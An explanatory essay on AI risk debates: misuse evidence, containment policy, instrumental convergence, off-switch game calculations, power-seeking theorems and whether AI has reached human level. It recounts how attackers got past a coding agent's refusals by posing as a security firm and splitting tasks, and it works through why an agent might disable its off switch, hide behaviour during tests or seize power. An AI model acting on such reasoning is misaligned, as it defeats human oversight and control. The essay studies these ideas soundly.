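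Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what AI systems can do and hides who is responsible for them. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." The harms they listed had already happened. Companies had taken artists' work without permission, paid people to filter disturbing outputs until some developed post-traumatic stress, flooded the public with synthetic media and concentrated power in a few hands. They wanted laws that require companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products do.

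The statement contains two arguments. The first is that the systems are too weak to pose the dangers described in the letter. This was reasonable for the models of early 2023, but it has since become less convincing than the rest of the statement. The second is that companies make decisions and should answer for them, which holds however capable the systems become. If the vaccine institute's AI system orders a dangerous strain, somebody still chose to give it a budget and access to the laboratory. Samuel would have agreed. Accountability works best for harms that someone can trace and pay for, like those on the list, and less well for a catastrophe after which no lawsuit is possible.

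### The evidence on misuse

State-backed hackers have already used AI for serious attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which got into a small number of its targets. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people intervened at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation.

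The hackers got past the model's training to refuse by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security firm and by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor had described this weakness seven months earlier, using the example of a fraudulent email. A model asked to write a persuasive message cannot determine whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, because the harm comes from how the attacker combines the pieces. The case also shows that a system can work largely on its own and still be a tool for misuse, since people chose the targets. The model also made errors, sometimes inventing login details or presenting public information as a secret it had uncovered.

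The evidence on biological weapons is thinner, and most of it concerns precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its newest model would significantly help someone with a basic technical education make such a weapon, and it added filters to block such requests. The decision reflects what the company feared and is little evidence of whether anyone could have succeeded.

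The best direct test is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or advice, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. All had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

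| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. The difference in success at growing cells could also be due to chance, though among those who succeeded, the people with AI did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

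The trial is good evidence that a model's high score on a biology exam does not mean it can turn a beginner into a virologist, but it is weaker evidence of safety. Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that more time or better models might have produced a difference. The models are more than a year old, and the trial did not test how much AI helps people who already have laboratory training.

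The evidence has moved furthest on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. Some of the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

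Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The study does not quite refute this. They had already objected to using charity as a test, because people often give willingly, and nobody in the study handed over a password or helped with a crime. But they based the prediction on the belief that people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, which now looks doubtful. They also thought that speed seldom matters outside games like chess, but here it seems to have mattered a great deal. Coached experts matched the AI once the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Its advantage came from producing more information faster, which is an ability political campaigns would pay for.

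### Access limits, liability and defence

In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1960s magazine article, the computer scientist Robert Fano compared the computer to a knife, which can kill people but which nobody would think of banning. Most people who see AI as a tool agree that society should manage it rather than ban it, but they disagree about how much to restrict it.

One approach is to keep the most dangerous abilities away from most people. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, proposed tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that contain a model's parameters, and building safeguards into the models. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, replies that a serious version of this programme would fail to stop misuse and would damage freedom. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments could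 limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to make, but that AI is harder to contain because the methods for building it are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To make limits on AI last, a government would have to control what people may publish and release, and tighten those controls every year.

Thompson answers that unusual powers are justified because AI keeps acquiring dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions can help in the short run. A few months is a long time for a hospital that needs to repair its software, though the delay does little good if nobody uses it to prepare.

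Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, which gives companies a reason to be careful. Gebru and her colleagues want builders to be accountable for their products' outputs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider liability better suited to AI than rules based on guesses about future risks, but warn that it is often hard to prove what caused a harm and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful work. They also acknowledge, when discussing accidents, that bankrupting a careless company is little comfort if its mistake might also destroy civilisation. Liability also would not deter someone who wants to start an epidemic.

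That leaves defence, which they favour most. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) points out that banks already use AI to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and suggests that a model trained on a power grid's normal readings could spot an intrusion before it damages equipment. Software defenders can also search their own code for weaknesses before an attacker does. Automated tools that anyone could download have for years been better than people at finding certain flaws, yet they have mostly helped defenders. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would have suppliers screen orders for synthetic genetic material and keep track of dangerous substances, since an attacker needs materials as well as instructions.

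The record is less reassuring for those who cannot defend themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that when computer worms first spread, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and small government offices to be at real risk this time. They also concede that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that defence requires, so someone could agree with all their recommendations and still doubt that they will be carried out in time.

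### When nobody is directing the system

*AI is not normal technology* accepts some of these policies but rejects the reasoning behind them. It argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. That inference does look weak, because effects that start gradually can later become sudden.

A deeper objection is that the view assumes a person directs the system. Narayanan and Kapoor address this by arguing that companies will keep people in control because badly controlled AI is bad business. Companies will always be tempted to let AI run large tasks from end to end, they argue, but the risks will restrain them. Their opponents think competition will gradually remove that restraint. A firm that lets its agents work overnight without approval may outcompete one that waits for a manager each morning, and may keep doing so for years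 before anything goes badly wrong.

The paperclip robot fails its first test because it misbehaves openly. A system that could recognise tests might behave well on every small task and differently on a large one, which would make its record a poor guide to its future behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it, since developers can examine a system from the inside. Those who fear AI agents doubt that detection will keep up with systems more intelligent than their examiners, and some of them would build only AI that stays a tool.

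Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the defences against misuse would work against a system with aims of its own. They are partly right, since a supplier that screens orders for genetic material does not need to know whether a person or a machine placed them. But in the second pathogen story the order comes from a respected institute with a good reason to study viruses, and a screener who checks the customer's credentials would probably approve it. Some defences against misuse could also make such a system more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing models openly, so that defenders everywhere can use them and no single company holds too much power. They admit that if AI turned out to be an uncontrollable superintelligence, the same policy could help to release it.

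## The view that the danger is an agent more intelligent than we are

People who fear AI as an agent think the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because an agent that plans better will also be better at getting around whatever its owners have put in its way. A bomb does not plan, so a designer can make it a thousand times more powerful without making it any better at escaping control. Better engineering has made nuclear weapons easier to control. Many modern warheads need a code before anyone can arm them, and their explosives are hard to set off by accident.

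Their argument has four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system will pursue goals and choose its own steps toward them.
2. People cannot yet specify the goals they want such a system to have, or check which goals it has ended up with.
3. Most goals give an agent reasons to survive, to protect those goals and to gain resources, even at people's expense.
4. An agent much more intelligent than people would win a conflict with them.

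If all four hold, whoever builds such an agent with present methods will probably lose control of it, however good their intentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the strongest form of this view. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI and, as their book's title indicates, they expect everyone to die as a result.

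### Goals that nobody chose

In this argument, a system has a goal, conscious or not, if it keeps steering toward some outcome and finds another route when something blocks the first. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks why an AI that plays chess, writes emails and directs air traffic should want to do any of these things, since most technology has desires only in a loose and metaphorical sense. The question is fair for a chess program, but it has less force against the agents that companies now sell, which are useful because they keep working for hours despite setbacks. Whether a system without goals could do the same work is a separate dispute.

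Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a very intelligent agent would not necessarily have good goals. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent has for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful for silly goals as well as noble ones. A brilliant agent could value nothing except calculating the digits of pi. Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood morality would be motivated by it. Bostrom replied that an agent might lack whatever faculty that understanding requires and still plan superbly.

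This seems right, but it is a claim about which agents are possible, and Bostrom acknowledged that not every combination would be easy to build. He also thought that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Language models make that look doubtful, because they learn a great deal about human values from human writing, and there is no obvious way to produce one whose only goal is to count sand.

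In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell attributes the difficulty to the people who set the goals, because they cannot necessarily articulate what they value. In one of his examples, quoted in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, since that is the fastest way to run the trials. Researchers have seen the same fault on a tiny scale. They rewarded a simulated agent for leaving as few dry tomatoes as possible in view, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Russell writes on a lecture slide, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!", meaning that a more capable system would do more damage with the same kind of mistake.

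Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the whole argument, put the cancer case to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model. It suggested sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. He concludes that we can't assume a superintelligence would take its instructions as literally as the machines in the old examples do. His test suggests that those machines are a poor picture of language models, but it is weaker evidence about what such a system would do. People often know the right answer to a moral question and act otherwise, and a system with bad goals would have a reason to give the same reassuring reply.

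Yudkowsky and Soares do not think better wording would help, because engineers do not write goals into a modern AI system. The system acquires whatever goals happen to make it behave well in training. The two writers compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar gave them energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain none. Someone who knew only what evolution was selecting for would hardly have predicted these sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast applies if somebody builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", a condition quoted by Ethics Unwrapped.

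The comparison shows that a selection process can produce desires that fit its aim only under the original conditions. But unlike natural selection, engineers can look ahead. They can test a system in thousands of unusual situations and retrain it when it does something they dislike. How much this helps depends on whether they can distinguish a system that shares their aims from one that behaves well because it is being tested.

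### The same means to different ends

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that an agent with an odd goal could be dangerous even if the goal seemed harmless, as counting sand does. He expected advanced AI systems of any design to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these drives, and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition leaves room for designers to counteract them.

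Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. An agent that values only digits of pi, and feels nothing like human fear or greed, would still have reason to stay in existence, keep its goal unchanged and acquire more computers, because each would help it calculate more digits.

Even a modest goal may not remove the incentive to use more resources. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it could use more resources to check, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing it values by checking, it has no reason to stop.

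Bostrom allowed that an agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it in a bargain, and that it may leave resources alone if they take too much effort to acquire or if rivals already hold them. Philosophers disagree about the item he considered most fundamental, the protection of one's present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality requires it, whereas Gallow finds it the most plausible item on the list.

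### The off switch

Russell summarises the reasoning about survival as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and a short calculation illustrates it. Suppose an agent gets 100 points for finishing a task, and there is a 20 percent chance that people will switch it off first. It could disable the switch, but would lose 5 points by doing so. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If it disables the switch, it gets 100 − 5 = 95. An agent that simply maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch. More generally, such an agent will prevent shutdown whenever the chance of shutdown times the value of the task is greater than the points it would lose by doing so, and here 20 is greater than 5.

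Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, found a way to give a robot a reason to let a human switch it off. Their robot tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without asking the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the numbers are the same as before, except that the agent now thinks the task has an 80 percent chance of being worth 100 to people and a 20 percent chance of being harmful, with a value of −100. The people know whether the task is harmful and will press the switch only if it is. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, as before. If it disables the switch, it goes ahead in both cases and can expect 80 − 20 − 5 = 55.

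| What the agent does | Sure that the task is good | Unsure what people want |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 80 | 80 |
| Disables the switch | 95 | 55 |

The chance of shutdown is 20 percent in both columns. In the first, shutdown is bad luck, like a power cut, and has nothing to do with whether the task was worth doing. In the second, it means the task was a mistake, so an agent that wants to help is better off being stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human chooses rationally, a robot that wants to help never does better by bypassing the human, and does strictly worse if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting then beats the robot's best alternative by the smaller of the expected gain from good actions (80 here) and the expected harm from bad ones (20). Their game has no penalty for disabling the switch, so the advantage there would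 be 20, rather than the 25 in this example.

The result weakens if people make mistakes. Suppose they make the wrong choice with probability *q*, whether the task is good or bad. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 80 − 100*q*, and the agent will disable the switch if people are wrong more than a quarter of the time. An agent that is 99 percent sure the task is good will disable it if they are wrong more than 6 percent of the time. Disabling the switch can be the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a superintelligent agent might have equally good grounds for regarding all of us as toddlers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

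Making the agent less sure of itself strengthens its reason to wait but also makes it less useful, and this trade-off gets worse as the agent has more actions to choose from. The agent might have other ways to learn what people want, in which case it could disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

The most serious limit of the game is that it assumes the robot aims to do what is good for the human, which is why the robot defers. An agent that was unsure what people want, and indifferent to it, would have no such reason to defer. Engineers would no longer have to write down everything that people value, which is real progress, but they would still have to get one goal right and be able to tell that they had.

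### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Some researchers, including LeCun, have suspected that talk of machines seeking survival and power just projects human instincts onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward. The agent moves between states by choosing actions, and it follows the best possible policy for collecting rewards.

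They defined the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, on average, over many possible goals. For instance, if each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck forever in one state gets one half on average. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in takes the better one and gets two thirds on average. More options mean more power in this sense, and shutdown leaves only one option.

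The theorem concerns which choice is best under most rewards. If an agent must end up permanently in one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and is rewarded only for that final state, then four different rewards can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of these arrangements, so in the other 18 the best policy is to avoid it. With a thousand states, the best policy would avoid shutdown in 999 of every thousand arrangements. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version. Roughly, if the options that one action leads to include a copy of the options that another leads to, the first action is best under at least as many arrangements of rewards as the second. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even ones unrelated to the game's score.

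This is a good answer to the suspicion about human instincts, because the agents in the proof have none. But the proof does not show that any particular AI system will seek power. The theorem covers perfect policies in finite settings where the agent can see everything, and Turner and colleagues note that trained systems are rarely perfect. It also gives every arrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power from others.

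Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed one of these limits, the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They showed that agents tend to seek power if, roughly, changing their goals would redirect their choices toward different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems, predicting that they tend to seek power for most reward functions "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". How far they do so depends on training and cannot be determined from the mathematics.

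Thorstad's objection is more basic because it concerns the counting itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of the rewards send the agent there. If agents would really behave this way, the danger has an easy remedy. But a clever agent would surely see that Dreamland is only shutdown spread over more states, so the number of states in a diagram is a bad guide to what agents do. This undermines the step from "most reward functions" to "most agents we are likely to build".

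He makes the same point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the share of shuffled values that favour committing a crime. But the extra options don't make him more likely to commit one, because his values did not come from a shuffle.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what it would then choose. He first separates two claims that Bostrom treated as one, that something is useful to have and that it is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure.

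He shows that an agent with random desires and only two options is equally likely to prefer either. An agent with more options or a series of decisions is biased toward acts whose results are more certain, toward acts that allow more choices later, and, in many cases, toward keeping its present desires. None of these is a bias toward survival as such. Suppose an agent can play Russian roulette or take a safe option that ends the game, and that it faces the same choice again each time it survives. The bias toward acts that allow more choices later makes it more likely to play.

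A real bias can also be small. Gallow observes that someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but only weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe.

Defenders of the argument can reply that an agent's desires will come from training, not a random draw. Companies train agents to finish long tasks in spite of obstacles, which might well favour survival and resources far more than a random draw would. Christiano had the same concern about training for reward. But companies also train their agents to follow instructions and to stop when told, so the strength of the reply depends on what training produces. Gallow himself says this calls for careful empirical work.

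Another reply is that power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for us. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent does not want, so nobody can say that the drawbacks are small without knowing the agent's desires. He is only partly right, because effort and the risk of failure generally do shrink as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants. But if the agent minds harming people, that drawback does not shrink in the same way.

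Thorstad builds his main objection on this proviso. Money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A prediction of catastrophe therefore has to show not only that agents would find power useful, but that they would want it so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathize with this point and compare AI systems with states, which seek power but do not destroy every competitor.

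The shutdown calculation can include such scruples. The agent disabled the switch because doing so lost it 5 and gained it 20. If it also minded deceiving or hurting the people who wanted to stop it, and that raised the loss to 25, it would leave the switch alone. But scruples with a fixed weight can be outweighed. If the task were worth 1,000, the same 20 percent chance of shutdown would mean that disabling the switch gained the agent 200 and still lost it only 25. An agent with very ambitious goals would need scruples strong enough to match them, or a rule it would not break for any gain.

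### Who would win, and which step matters most

The publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on Schweitzer Online says that a superintelligence would crush us in a conflict and that the contest "wouldn't even be close". This is plausible if the gap in intelligence is very large. Humans dominate other animals through planning and through tools, such as the rifle, that a gorilla could not have foreseen. The claim is much less plausible for an agent only slightly more intelligent than one person, since clever people do not usually defeat governments. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people can withhold the money, equipment and access an agent needs. A good enough planner might obtain these by persuading people or breaking into computers, so the danger depends heavily on how large the gap is and how quickly AI could open it.

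An agent that expected to lose a conflict with us would also have good reason to cooperate. Bostrom warned that if it could later gain more by destroying us, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Years of good conduct while such an agent was weak would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was strong.

Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad analyses, has more premises, each conditional on those before it. A reader can therefore estimate a probability for each premise and multiply them to get the probability of the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four steps above an 80 percent chance, given the earlier ones, should give the conclusion a 41 percent chance. If they lower the second step to 10 percent, the conclusion's probability falls to 5 percent.

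Lowering any other step to 10 percent would do the same, but the others depend on the second. Companies are working to make the first step true, since they want agents that pursue goals. The third step correctly describes what would be useful to an agent, but whether the agent acts on it depends on what else it values, as Thorstad's bank and the off-switch game both show. The fourth matters only if the agent has a reason to fight. So the argument depends mostly on the claim that people cannot give an AI system the goals they want and check that they have succeeded.

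The claim that a system would be misaligned supports the conclusion only if the misalignment is severe. Thorstad points out that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, but nobody would fear it. Its goals would have to be wrong enough that it would accept humans losing control in order to achieve them. He thinks a superintelligence could recognize that this was wrong even if its training were far from perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that recognizing this is the easy part, and that nothing in present methods ensures that a system will act on it.

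## Has AI reached human level?

The arguments about power-seeking concern agents at least as capable as the people who oversee them, and some people say AI has already reached that level. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had proposed an odd test, whether AI could build a technology company worth a billion dollars, and Huang remarked that nobody had said the company must stay that valuable. In the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*

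### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had made a more careful case in *Nature* in February. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answers yes. The four, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Such a system needs breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning that it does well in each. It does not need to be perfect or to have mastered everything, because no human meets either standard. It also does not need to work like a brain or outdo the best humans.

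They sort the evidence into three tiers, according to an article by Erika Johnson for their university. The first, Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judge that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and they do not require the third for human-level intelligence, since hardly any human has revolutionised a science. The evidence for the first tier is strong. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they identified the real people as human.

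Much of Chen and colleagues' argument is that we should judge machines as we judge each other, by what they say and do, which was also Turing's view. They note that we credit strangers with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for language models.

Their answers to objections follow from this. Language models confidently state falsehoods, but people also have false memories and biases. Models have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and paralysis did not make Stephen Hawking less intelligent. Models seldom start anything unasked, but an oracle like the one at Delphi would be intelligent if its answers were accurate, even if it waited for questions. If that last answer is right, a human-level AI could still be a tool.

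The answer about bodies is probably the best of these, but it does not fit the definition very well. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story points out that the definition takes humans as the standard. Some of the things humans do with their minds involve moving around, so anyone who requires those of AI too is only applying the definition. Another commenter, Will Conner, thinks general intelligence may require the ability to form new goals in new situations, and finds the remark about the oracle too hasty. He has a point, because an oracle could not run a shop, where much of the work is noticing what needs doing.

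### What the critics say

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the same page, rejects the inference from behaviour to intelligence. If a table listed a good reply to everything anyone could type, a machine could pass any typed test by looking up its answers there, without being intelligent. Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the visible universe. Maudlin says this doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that good answers do not prove intelligence. He is right about that, but he adds that language models show how small an unintelligent system with good answers can be. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. A model is far too small to contain the table, so it must work out most of its answers in some other way.

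In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to the claim that AI has reached human level. He argues that we know language models work by predicting tokens statistically, and that this explains their behaviour without intelligence. Establishing AGI, in his view, would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot explain. This seems too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do by the firing of nerve cells, the same reasoning would imply that people are not intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts the next token also does little to explain why it got a particular proof right. Leon Bergen says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

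The strongest objection is that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are a poor measure of how well AI does real work. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill, and that companies train their models on material very similar to the questions. In one comparison they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. On this view, a system that cannot tell when a question is beyond its ability lacks part of general intelligence, even if it passes many exams.

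Their assessment of mathematics held up less well. They played down AI's solutions to problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the models had recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure. Within the year, AI had proved results that were clearly not obscure.

*Turing cycles* (2026) makes a simpler complaint, that the *Nature* article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because an ordinary ten-year-old has general intelligence but could not do most adult jobs. The article makes a good case that language models are generally intelligent in the way the child is. Whether they match an adult across the range of mental work is a separate question, and answering it requires checking them on each kind of work.

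### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, whose opinions of current AI differ considerably. To measure AGI, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test scores and that most modern intelligence tests follow. They take ten abilities from the theory, each worth 10 points.

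| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has parts that are scored separately. Retrieving, for instance, has 6 points for fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and 4 for not making things up. GPT-5 got 4 points for fluency and none for not making things up. Storing is tested with questions such as what the main conflict was in a film the user showed the system last weekend. Neither model scored any points for storing, because their parameters stay fixed after training and each conversation starts afresh.

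GPT-5's total depends on how the abilities are weighted. Memory storage, memory retrieval and working memory together account for 30 of the 100 points. If they counted as a single ability, GPT-5 would have 49 points out of 70 for the other seven and 2.7 out of 10 for memory, which comes to 65 percent instead of 57. If the total were simply the score of the weakest ability, it would be zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call equal weights one reasonable choice among several, and warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the conditions of the memory tests are also a matter of choice. Full marks require mastery of everything tested, which is more than a university degree guarantees.

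In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' site still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the much stronger models of late 2026 have no official total. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examined the missing points ability by ability and expected ordinary engineering to recover nearly all of them. On one test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o had scored 44 percent and GPT-5 scored 71, against a human average of 89. They thought only memory storage would need a breakthrough, one about as large as the first reasoning models. A model that gained every point except those for memory storage would have a total score of 90.

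It is unclear what would count as storing, though. An assistant can save notes in a file, search them later and so appear to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and do not accept them as a substitute for memory, partly because they become unwieldy as weeks of experience accumulate. Google DeepMind's framework differs on this point.

### The median adult

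Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. An assistant with a good built-in filing system might therefore pass their memory tests but fail the other set of memory tests.

Their procedure is stricter than most in other ways. The tasks should be private, so that no model can have seen them in training, and an independent party should check them. The result is a profile showing the share of adults the system beats on each of the ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as attention, learning and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). The other two, problem-solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others. Kahn reads the framework as requiring AGI to match the median adult on all ten.

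Most adults would not clear that bar. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. But human abilities tend to go together. A single common factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). If the figure is 55 percent, and the scores are bell-shaped and all equally correlated, about one adult in eleven would pass.

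Nobody has published such a profile of a real system. Burnell and colleagues show three invented examples, and they consider the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition too poor to use. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for better tests.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks most tests measure skill at particular tasks when they should measure intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data.

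This conflicts directly with one of the answers in the *Nature* article. Critics say that children learn a concept from a few examples while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. That is true at chess, but anyone betting on which of the two would do better at an unfamiliar game would pick the faster learner, and general intelligence is supposed to help with unfamiliar games.

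Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, dates from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people see the rule within seconds. In late 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro became the first model to exceed 90 percent, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. It scored 54 percent on the harder second version, up from 18 percent for its predecessor. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 85 percent on that version (Doroshenko 2026, in *AI Benchmark Digest*).

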